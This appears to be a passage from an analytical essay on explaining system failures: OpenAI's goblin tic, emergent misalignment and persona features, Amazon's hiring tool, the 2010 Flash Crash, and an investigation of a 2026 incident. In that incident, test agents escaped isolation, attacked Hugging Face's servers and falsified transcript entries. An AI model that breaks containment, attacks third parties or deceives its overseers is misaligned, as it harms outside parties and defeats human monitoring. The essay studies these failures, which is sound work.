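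OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed that it mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, and they added an instruction to stop this. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the public learned of the instruction when OpenAI posted Codex's files online. The instruction, which appeared twice, was not to mention goblins, five other kinds of creature, or any other animal unless this was clearly relevant. OpenAI published its explanation later that week.

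### A habit and a single reply

Suppose a programmer asks ChatGPT why her software keeps crashing, and it tells her that a little goblin is eating the memory. OpenAI can explain how its models acquired a tendency to write such things, but it hasn't explained why a goblin appeared in this reply and not in the previous one.

The November figures show a rise of 175 per cent, or 275 mentions of goblins for every 100 at the old rate. If those 100 would have appeared anyway, in fairy tales and questions about folklore, the change in the model accounts for the other 175, or about 64 per cent of the total. Counting mentions cannot establish whether the change caused any particular one, such as the programmer's goblin.

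OpenAI's explanation also traces the habit to training, not to a mechanism inside the model. The reward changed the parameters, but the post doesn't describe what the changed parameters do when the model writes "goblin". Circuit tracing might show which features lead to the word in a particular reply, but OpenAI doesn't report using it. OpenAI didn't need that detail, since it could stop later models from learning the habit by removing the reward. A rejected job applicant would be less satisfied with this type of explanation, because she wants to know why she was rejected.

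Human institutions leave investigators with a similar gap: Vaughan could explain NASA's growing tolerance of O-ring damage, but not Lund's change of mind.

### How good the evidence is

OpenAI was investigating itself, and outsiders can't inspect the reward signal. This lack of access also limited research on an older tic. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward compared scientific abstracts by people with abstracts by GPT-3.5 and identified 21 words that the model seemed to overuse. They suspected that the cause was training on people's preferences between answers, but they couldn't examine the rewards to check. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that the mechanism remains unsettled.

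The weakest part of OpenAI's account is its explanation of how the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The company tracked how often a single model mentioned goblins with and without the personality during training, so anything else in the training that favoured goblins could have raised both rates. A better test would train two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without. OpenAI reports no such test, which would be expensive with a large model. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality after launch. The habit therefore didn't depend on users choosing the personality, but this doesn't show where it came from.

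In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with two small models whose parameters are public. They fine-tuned copies to mention goblins under one set of standing instructions, then tested them under others. When the training instruction was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. One model mentioned goblins in 60 per cent of its answers under that instruction and in 51 per cent under the others. When the training instructions described a playful mentor, rather like Nerdy, the habit appeared mostly under those instructions, with a difference of about 62 percentage points between them and the others.

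These models learned from examples rather than rewards, and they were much smaller than ChatGPT's. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks under one instruction also cheated in 54 per cent of its answers under an instruction that forbade it. The kind of transfer OpenAI describes can evidently happen, but it isn't automatic. The reused answers may therefore have mattered more than the transfer. OpenAI found goblins in those answers but doesn't report how much the answers contributed to the habit.

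The post also doesn't explain why a signal for nerdiness favoured goblins. The habit was easy to investigate because it was harmless and anyone could search for the word. A model that gave slightly worse advice to some of its users would be harder to investigate, because there would be no such word to count.

### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues described a more troubling habit in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code containing a security flaw. According to Nature Asia's press summary (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave disturbing answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. One response to a request for philosophical thoughts suggested that AI should enslave humanity.

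Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and they discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect didn't arise when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational. So it seems to have mattered that the model was learning to give insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

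OpenAI knew about the goblin habit and had to look for its cause in training. Here the researchers had chosen the training themselves, so they knew the cause from the start. They didn't know why such narrow training had such a broad effect.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the answer inside the model. They first showed that training on other kinds of flawed data could have the same effect as training on insecure code. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Copies trained on the incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on the correct ones did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a copy trained on bad car advice was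 asked for quick ways to make money, and the first item on its list was robbing a bank.

The researchers then trained a second network to break GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Claude. They proceeded as follows:

1. They gave 44 questions to the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and measured how active each feature was.
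2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They increased each of these in the original model to see whether it would start to misbehave.
4. They kept the ten with the strongest effects, and checked that reducing them made the misaligned models behave better.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Increasing it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers. Reducing it almost eliminated misaligned answers from the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well on one trained on bad legal advice. Among the models they studied, the change in this feature separated every misaligned model from every well-behaved one.

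They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from the text it was first trained on. Some of these characters are more likely than others to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them, including their other behaviour. A reasoning model rewarded for insecure code referred to a "bad boy persona" in its chain of thought.

The feature could also warn developers earlier than they were warned in the goblin case. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the feature's activity rose substantially once 5 per cent of the examples were bad. Their tests detected misbehaviour only at 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. A developer who already knew which feature to watch might therefore stop training before the model visibly misbehaved.

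### What the persona explanation leaves open

Wang and colleagues describe their task as "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had questions that brought it out, and could compare two models that differed only by a brief period of training. Someone investigating a commercial model will often have none of these advantages.

Their first account was also incomplete, because they had looked only at features that became more active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that training on the bad advice also weakened features connected with giving ordinary, helpful answers. Restoring one of these features brought the misalignment score of every affected model below 1 per cent. The harmful training had evidently strengthened some features and weakened others, and either group might be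 the better place to intervene.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn repeated much of the work on four models with public parameters. They found a single feature that made one model misbehave in 62 per cent of its answers, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But only a fifth of the features they had picked as likely causes produced misalignment, and those whose activity had changed most were no more likely to do so than the others. A large change in a feature's activity is therefore not much evidence that it causes misalignment until somebody tests it.

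Vetter and colleagues also tried to find the source of the personas by searching a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features. They found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI model had written from the same material did. The stories' content therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the question-and-answer format, or something about the way models write, seems to matter as well.

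A more basic objection is that a feature found in a model that already misbehaves may reflect the change without having caused it. Experiments that increase or reduce the feature partly answer this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by identifying the relevant pattern before any harmful training and then intervening on it.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment, and reports that the effect is brittle and depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model quickly, but this turned out to depend largely on the length of the answers. Wang and colleagues had reported a similar cure with 120 examples of secure code. The newer result doesn't show that theirs was an artefact, but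 somebody should check whether answer length explains it too.

Even if the persona explanation is right, it explains a disposition, as the goblin explanation does. It says why a model that has learned bad advice about cars might recommend crime, but not why it suggested a bank robbery on this occasion. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, came closer to explaining particular answers. They took prompts to which the same model sometimes gave a good answer and sometimes a bad one, and estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer. In simplified form:

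contribution ≈ (how strongly the feature affects the answer's probability) × (its activity − its average activity)

The method gives no weight to a feature that could produce a bad answer but was no more active than usual, so it looks for what did cause an answer rather than what could have. For emergent misalignment, Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the results over 35 pairs of answers to reduce noise, so their result explains a type of answer rather than a single one. Chance also limits what any such method could find. Both answers in a pair followed the same prompt, so the model began each from the same internal state, and the random choice of words made them differ. An investigator can explain why a bad answer was likely and, if somebody recorded the random choices, show which ones led to it, but there may be no further reason why it appeared on that occasion.

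### Amazon's hiring tool

Battistoli used Amazon's abandoned hiring software to argue that companies can't audit such systems. The story comes from Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report that relied on five people familiar with the project. A team at Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to review job applicants' CVs and rate each applicant from one to five stars. By 2015, the company had realised that its system wasn't treating men and women equally for software jobs and other technical posts.

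The team could say where the bias came from. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) explains that the programs had learned from CVs submitted over ten years, mostly by men. The team also knew some of the effects. According to passages of the Reuters report reproduced by the blog Superpunch (2018), the software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

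Battistoli tells the story differently in his comment on Schliesser's post. His example of a favoured verb is "conquered". He blames Amazon's preference for hiring and promoting men, whereas Reuters pointed to the shortage of women among the applicants. He also goes straight from the story to a claim about large language models, although these programs were not large language models.

More importantly, he says that Amazon retrained the software endlessly and could not get rid of the unwanted results. But according to Reuters, Amazon did make the programs neutral towards the particular terms it had found. It had no guarantee that they wouldn't find other ways of sorting candidates that discriminated against women. A program that ignores the word "women's" can still respond to a verb, a hobby or a school that is more common among one sex. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped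 using an AI-based hiring tool* gives this as the reason the company abandoned the tool by early 2017.

OpenAI was in a better position than Amazon because it could remove the reward that had favoured goblins and still train a useful model. Amazon's software learned its bias from the same CVs it was using to learn what made a good applicant. OpenAI could also check its fix by counting a few words, and missing one would have done little harm. Amazon would have had to test for every characteristic that might stand in for an applicant's sex, including those nobody had thought of.

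Bias may not have been Amazon's only reason for giving up. Arab News (2018) reports that the technology was returning results "almost at random" when Amazon shut the project down. If so, fixing the bias completely would still have left the company with a tool that couldn't choose good applicants of either sex.

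## The Flash Crash of 2010: a market nobody could follow as it fell

ChatGPT and Amazon's hiring software learned their behaviour from data, so the people responsible for them had to find out afterwards what that behaviour was. Most of the programs that traded in American markets on 6 May 2010 followed rules written by people, and each program's owner could explain what it did. That afternoon these programs, and the people trading alongside them, produced one of the fastest falls in stock market history and then an almost equally fast recovery. Investigators still disagree about what caused the fall, even though they had a record of every trade in the market where it began.

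### Thirty-six minutes

The Flash Crash began in Chicago, in the market for stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value rises and falls with an index of share prices. An investor who owns shares can sell such contracts as insurance, called a hedge, because she gains on them if share prices drop. The most heavily traded was the E-mini, which follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One E-mini contract was worth about $55,000 that day.

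The fullest official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and shares. Bad news from Europe had unsettled investors since the morning, and liquidity was thinning, so it was getting harder to trade without moving the price. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. The program was designed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went. According to *Financial Planning*, the trader had chosen it from a pull-down menu. The company had once spread a sale of similar size over more than five hours, but this one took about twenty minutes.

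The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. Arbitrageurs were also among them, buying the cheaper futures and simultaneously selling the matching shares to profit from the price gap. Their share sales spread the fall from Chicago to the stock exchanges.

At 2.41 the high-frequency traders began selling what they had bought, and the price of the E-mini dropped by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. In one 14-second stretch, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, because they were mostly passing the same contracts to each other. By 2.45 and 28 seconds, buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of what they had offered at the start of the day.

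At that second, the exchange's computer stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It was applying a rule about stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, and the rule halted trading whenever a cascade like this was about to move the price by more than six index points, or roughly half a per cent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could take place. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does every morning, and the price steadied and began to rise.

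Many individual shares went on falling. Trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, so some of the usual buyers had disappeared. Sellers' orders then reached stub quotes, which are absurd offers, such as a penny for a share, that dealers post when they must quote a price but don't want to trade. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3.08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the plunge.

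### Simple rules in combination

The trouble came from how the trading rules interacted. Taken alone, the fund's program is easy to explain in one sentence, and so is a stop order. Some of the high-frequency traders' programs were more elaborate, and their owners kept them secret, but the owners knew what they had written.

Suppose traders exchange 20,000 E-minis in one minute. In the next minute, the fund's program sells 9 per cent of that, or 1,800. High-frequency traders buy these contracts and pass them back and forth, which raises the volume to 60,000. The program now sells 5,400, although no new investors have arrived who want to keep them. These figures are invented, but the CFTC and SEC described this kind of loop. The program was set to sell more when trading was heavy, which is normally sensible because heavy trading suggests that the market can absorb more. That afternoon, though,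 much of the heavy trading came from traders trying to resell contracts they had just bought from the fund.

The firms' own automatic pauses also made the fall worse. It is prudent for one firm to stop buying when prices make no sense, but when many firms stop at once, almost no buyers are left.

Nobody could have seen this by reading one program, and nobody could read them all. The exchange publishes prices and quantities but not traders' names, and other traders didn't know how much the fund still had to sell. The market was opaque, in Humphreys's sense, to everyone in it, even though every part of it was clear to someone. This resembles the accidents that Perrow thought operators could not understand in time, and groups of interacting AI agents may present the same difficulty. A decision-maker made entirely of readable rules can therefore be as hard to follow as a learned model if enough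 of the rules respond to each other.

### Five months of explanations

The first explanation was a rumour, circulating on the evening of the crash, that Citigroup had made erroneous trades. In a popular version, someone had typed "billion" instead of "million". CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, did not usually discuss individual customers, but it announced the same day that Citigroup's trading did not appear irregular. No investigation has found a typing error.

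Twelve days after the crash, the CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which offered several hypotheses and no conclusion. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that the regulators suspected heavy selling of E-minis, but allowed that the fall in futures might have been a result of the turmoil rather than its trigger. They also suspected stub quotes, automatic stop orders, and the differences between exchanges, some of which had slowed trading in a share while others carried on. They called the reconstruction of a few hours of trading "an enormous undertaking", because each market kept its own records and the data were neither standardised nor fully automated.

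In June, Nanex, a company that sells market data, suggested that quote stuffing might explain the crash. It had found floods of orders on the stock exchanges, which it thought traders might be sending to slow down their rivals' information. The regulators investigated and rejected this as the cause. An academic blogger who had earlier found the idea interesting accepted their answer in *Did a denial-of-service attack cause the flash crash?*, published by Princeton's CITP.

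The joint report, dated 30 September and released on 1 October, identified the fund's sale as the trigger for the crash in an already fragile market. It didn't name the fund, but the press soon reported that it was Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas.

### The fund's defenders

CME Group (2010) replied on the day the report came out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded on 6 May. In the three and a half minutes before the price hit its low, the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales. It sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising again. CME Group considered the orders a legitimate hedge by an investor with a $75 billion portfolio.

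CME Group had an interest in the matter because the crash had started on its exchange, but its figures fit the regulators' well. By the regulators' count, the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45, so it sold the remaining 40,000 or so, or 53 per cent, during the recovery. The fund's low share of trading in the worst minutes is also compatible with the 9 per cent rule, because the program worked from the previous minute's volume. If trading doubled from one minute to the next, the program would have sold only 4.5 per cent of the new total.

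The two sides mostly agreed about the numbers but disagreed about what they implied. The fund's sales mattered more than their 1.3 per cent share of the day's volume suggests, because most of that volume came from traders who bought and sold again, while the fund needed buyers who would hold what it sold. But CME Group was right that a cause ought to explain the timing, and it is awkward for the regulators' account that the fund kept selling while prices recovered.

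According to aiCIO, Nanex obtained the fund's own trading records and came to a similar view. It argued that the fund had only placed orders that waited for a buyer, which would make it harder to say that the fund had driven the price down. One critic in Euromoney's *Securities trading* instead blamed another trader's sale of 3,000 contracts, which he said used up the waiting buy orders at many price levels at once and led to a burst of data that overwhelmed other systems. He asked why the regulators had not named that seller. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, answered that the regulators had enough information to determine the cause.

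The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen also worked with data from Nanex and the fund but, unlike Nanex, they found that about half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. They also found that the seller had timed trades to benefit from brief price rises, whereas the regulators suggested that it had followed the volume target blindly. In a passage quoted by the brokerage blog Themis Trading, they suggest that the crash "cannot be attributed to a single agent" and came from the interaction of several.

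### Sixteen fast accounts

The most detailed academic study, *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, appeared in 2017, seven years after its first draft. They used confidential records that identified the buying and selling accounts in every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, more than 15,000 accounts in all. They looked for accounts that had bought and sold throughout each day from 3 to 5 May while holding little at any time. They called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest of this group Market Makers.

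| | High Frequency Traders | Market Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts active on an average day, 3–5 May | 15 | 189 |
| Share of trading, 3–5 May | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of trading, 6 May | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| Largest combined position, in contracts | about 4,000 | about 1,500 |

The last row explains much of the fall in price. While the price was falling, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The intermediaries together never held more than a few thousand contracts, either before or during the fall, so other traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, had to buy most of the rest, and they would do so only at a lower price.

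Kirilenko and his co-authors then asked whether the fast accounts had behaved differently during the fall. For every second, they compared the change in these accounts' holdings with price changes in that second and the 20 before it. The relationship during the fall was almost the same as at other times for the fast accounts, but it changed significantly for the slower Market Makers.

The fast traders could still have contributed to the crash by trading as they always did. The 16 accounts were normally very good at trading just before the price moved. From 3 to 5 May, for example, they made 34 per cent of the purchases in which the buyer accepted a waiting seller's price, but 58 per cent of the last hundred such purchases before that price rose. On a calm day, this costs slower traders a little money. On 6 May, the same accounts quickly sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause,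 and the price fell further as they sold.

In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash "but contributed to it". The summary of the published version says only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change. The published paper also explains that its comparison of holdings and prices can't show causes, because each affects the other. That position seems more defensible, but it leaves open what part high-frequency traders played in the crash, which most readers wanted the study to answer.

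The study was not an independent check on the regulators either. Kirilenko had worked for the CFTC, and the joint report's account of the E-mini relied partly on an early version of the same analysis. Few outsiders could repeat the work, because the data are confidential.

### The trader in west London

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, whom the joint report had not mentioned, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in Hounslow, in west London. His program placed large sell orders slightly above the current price and moved them whenever the price came near, so they hardly ever traded. Other traders saw what looked like many sellers and lowered their own prices. Sarao could then buy cheaply, cancel the false orders and sell when the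 price recovered.

The CFTC alleged that on 6 May Sarao's orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. It argued that they added to the imbalance between sellers and buyers that helped cause the crash. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

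His plea established that he had cheated but not that he had caused the crash, and there are good reasons to doubt that he did. He switched the program off at about 2.40, before the steepest part of the fall. He had also used such methods on many other days when nothing unusual happened. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin examined the waiting orders as well as the trades and thought it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data.

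In the CFTC's defense, it only called him a contributor. Selling pressure that has no effect on an ordinary day may matter when hardly any buyers are left, and traders who had lowered their prices or withdrawn because of his orders would not all have come back within a minute. This argument is plausible, but it also applies to almost everyone who was selling that afternoon.

Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected Sarao's method with the data they used. The data included every trade but left out orders that never led to a trade, such as the ones a spoofer places to mislead others. A record that is complete for one purpose can still lack what a later investigator needs.

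### What the evidence could not settle

Few people now dispute the sequence of events. The fund sold a very large volume into a market with few buyers, the intermediaries soon reached the limit of what they would hold, and arbitrageurs spread the fall to the stock exchanges. Nearly everyone also accepts that the interaction of many traders turned a decline into a crash. People still disagree about whether the crash would have happened without the fund's order, and how much the high-frequency traders and Sarao contributed to it.

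These questions are about what would have happened otherwise, so investigators can't answer them directly from a list of trades. They can't rerun 6 May without the fund, the way they could resubmit a job application to a language model with one name changed. Researchers can build a simulated market and remove the fund's order from it, but they have to guess how thousands of traders would have responded to its absence, and the result depends on that guess. Aldrich and his co-authors built a simulated market in which a large sale could produce a crash without any spoofing, which shows that such a crash is possible but not that it happened on 6 May.

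The Flash Crash therefore fits the auditor argument poorly. The auditors had legal powers, expert staff and a far more precise record of the trades than the Rogers Commission had of the evening before Challenger's launch. They could also question the people who had written the rules. They have reconstructed the crash very well, but its cause is still disputed after more than fifteen years, and that can happen without a learned model.

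### Stopping a market without understanding it

The exchange's five-second pause was the most successful decision of the afternoon, and it did not require anyone to understand why prices were falling. Five seconds is too short for a person to find that out. The rule triggered a pause based on how far the next trades would move the price, regardless of whether the selling came from a hedge, a fraud or a typing error. CME Group credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders, which started the recovery. The timing supports this, but with a single case nobody can rule out that the price was about to turn anyway.

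CME Group urged regulators to require similar pauses everywhere. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC had approved a trial rule that stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. A later system, limit up–limit down, prevents trades outside a band around the recent price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. The regulators also effectively banned stub quotes.

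Unlike a rule aimed at mutual funds or spoofers, these rules limit the damage even from causes that nobody has thought of. They also have drawbacks. On 24 August 2015, the newer system paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares, and with so many prices missing, traders found it harder to work out what the funds were worth. A pause in one market can also push selling into another that is still open, which was one of the regulators' worries in May 2010. Nor does a pause explain what caused the fall. American government bonds had their own flash event in October 2014.

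### The Consolidated Audit Trail

To make crashes easier to explain afterwards, the SEC in 2012 ordered the stock exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It would track every order for American shares and options from when it was placed until it was cancelled or led to a trade. Investigators would no longer have to spend months piecing together records from different markets, and they would see the cancelled orders too.

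The SEC approved the detailed plan only in 2016, and the project fell years behind. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* puts the cost of building the system so far at more than $500 million, and the original budget for 2025 alone at over $248 million. Much of the dispute has been over who should pay. According to the CAT NMS Plan's website, the exchanges and the self-regulatory body paid the whole cost at first. In 2023 the SEC approved a scheme that also charged brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and an industry group sued, and a federal appeals court struck the scheme down in July 2025. The court put its decision on hold to give the SEC time for an economic analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025).

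The SEC approved new funding arrangements for the Consolidated Audit Trail database on 16 March 2026 and further savings eleven days later. It is also reconsidering the whole project. In a consultation opened in April and summarised in Deloitte's *SEC Requests Feedback on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), it asks what the database is for, who should run it and whether its detailed record of what investors do with their money threatens privacy and civil liberties. Accounting Today reports that the SEC may fund and run the database itself, but probably not before late 2027.

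Even a finished Audit Trail would record only part of another Flash Crash, because it covers shares and options but not futures, where the 2010 crash began. Investigators would still have to match its records with those of the Chicago exchange, although both would be much better organized than they were in 2010.

XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) describes the savings of March 2026, which include keeping data for a shorter time. Storing every order in the American stock market is expensive, and most investigations probably need only recent records. But the authorities took almost five years to charge Sarao, and could do so only because somebody had kept records of the orders he cancelled.

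## The Hugging Face incident of 2026: reconstructing what 1,200 AI agents did

The investigators of the Flash Crash could see every trade in the E-mini market, but not what the traders had been thinking. In August 2026, three researchers were investigating a cyberattack in which more than a thousand AI agents took part. These agents produce a chain of thought as they work, so the researchers had their written reasoning, but far too much of it for three people to read.

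The month before, OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 began to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

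### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, The Next Web reports. A week later, the agents' activity brought down an internal system. OpenAI investigated and replaced the system, which erased the agents' messages. It approved new tests on 7 July.

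Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but it didn't know whose they were. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked for some login credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

Much of what the agents wrote was easy to understand. When one of them discovered the others, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" in its chain of thought. Anyone who saw that line in time would have known that the isolation had failed. People could therefore have understood at least part of the incident as it happened, but evidently nobody at OpenAI was reading enough of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI concedes in its own report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that some early signals "could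 have triggered an earlier response". It adds that it is judging with hindsight, which also made the warnings at NASA look clearer than they were at the time.

### Three people and six days

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and interviewed nine of its researchers.

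Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, answer seven questions agreed with OpenAI, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they concealed anything. OpenAI requested one of the questions, whether the test itself had contributed. It did not pay the investigators but gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000.

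They had two main bodies of evidence. One was a copy of the agents' main message board. Its 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought.

OpenAI had selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators didn't know how much was missing. On their second visit, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. The roughly 285 transcripts supplied by then evidently covered only a minority of what the agents had done.

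For the third visit, OpenAI searched more broadly and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to an agent in the collection. They concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't be very precise, because even if other agents had written 5 per cent of the messages, about 4 in 100 such samples would include at most one of those messages. But the collection was clearly much more complete than before.

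The record still had gaps. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, and none gave the times of individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent had happened to see the time, and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Some agents had also communicated in places the record didn't cover. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators noticed only small, obvious falsifications, but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

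OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said that the investigators told OpenAI after the first visit that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, and that they pieced together the agents' larger projects only on the third. An inquiry that ended after the first visit might have missed most of what happened.

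### Almost a century of reading

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Suppose that the average was three million, that a token is three-quarters of a word, and that a person reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year:

1,300 × 3,000,000 × 0.75 = 2,925,000,000 words

2,925,000,000 ÷ 250 ÷ 60 = 195,000 hours

195,000 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 98 years

One reader would therefore need almost 100 working years to read the transcripts once. Reading the 122,000 pages that the Rogers Commission collected on the Challenger disaster would take about two working years, assuming 500 words a page.

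This is partly a matter of staffing. At the same speed, 6,000 people, as many as worked on the Challenger inquiry, could have read all the transcripts between them in 33 hours. But each person would have read less than a quarter of one transcript, and an agent's actions often made sense only alongside other agents' messages in other transcripts.

The messages were also hard to read out of context. The agents wrote them as folder names, which limited their length. One of the earliest ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The flaw that agent had to exploit affected nothing else in the program, which made its task impossible, so it was asking for suggestions. Other agents replied quickly, but a person would have needed the agent's transcript to understand the request.

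### Investigating AI with AI

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on this same model, and the rest on an unreleased research model. Copies of Sol searched the transcripts for certain kinds of behaviour, rated what they found and wrote summaries, and the investigators then read selected passages themselves. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

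The AI used in the investigation made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. It overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and it once reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and that they themselves probably missed others. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

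The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent gave an innocent description of a harmful change to Hugging Face's software, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of Sol review the episode, it suggested that the first copy might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change. The investigators worry that their account may be too charitable to the agents or make them look better coordinated than they were.

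They also could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. They saw no specific sign of this, but Cotra said their method was "completely not robust" to it. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Greenblatt called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", the slang term for careless AI output. Critics asked why the investigators hadn't also used another company's model. That would have been a useful check, since a model with different training might have made different mistakes and would have had no connection with the attack.

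The reliance on Sol matters most for claims that something did not happen. For example, Wijk and colleagues report that no agent in their transcripts tried to alert a human to what was going on, and that only three to six considered it. A person can check the few passages that Sol found, but to be sure that Sol missed none, someone would have to read all the transcripts, which would take a century.

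### What the agents did

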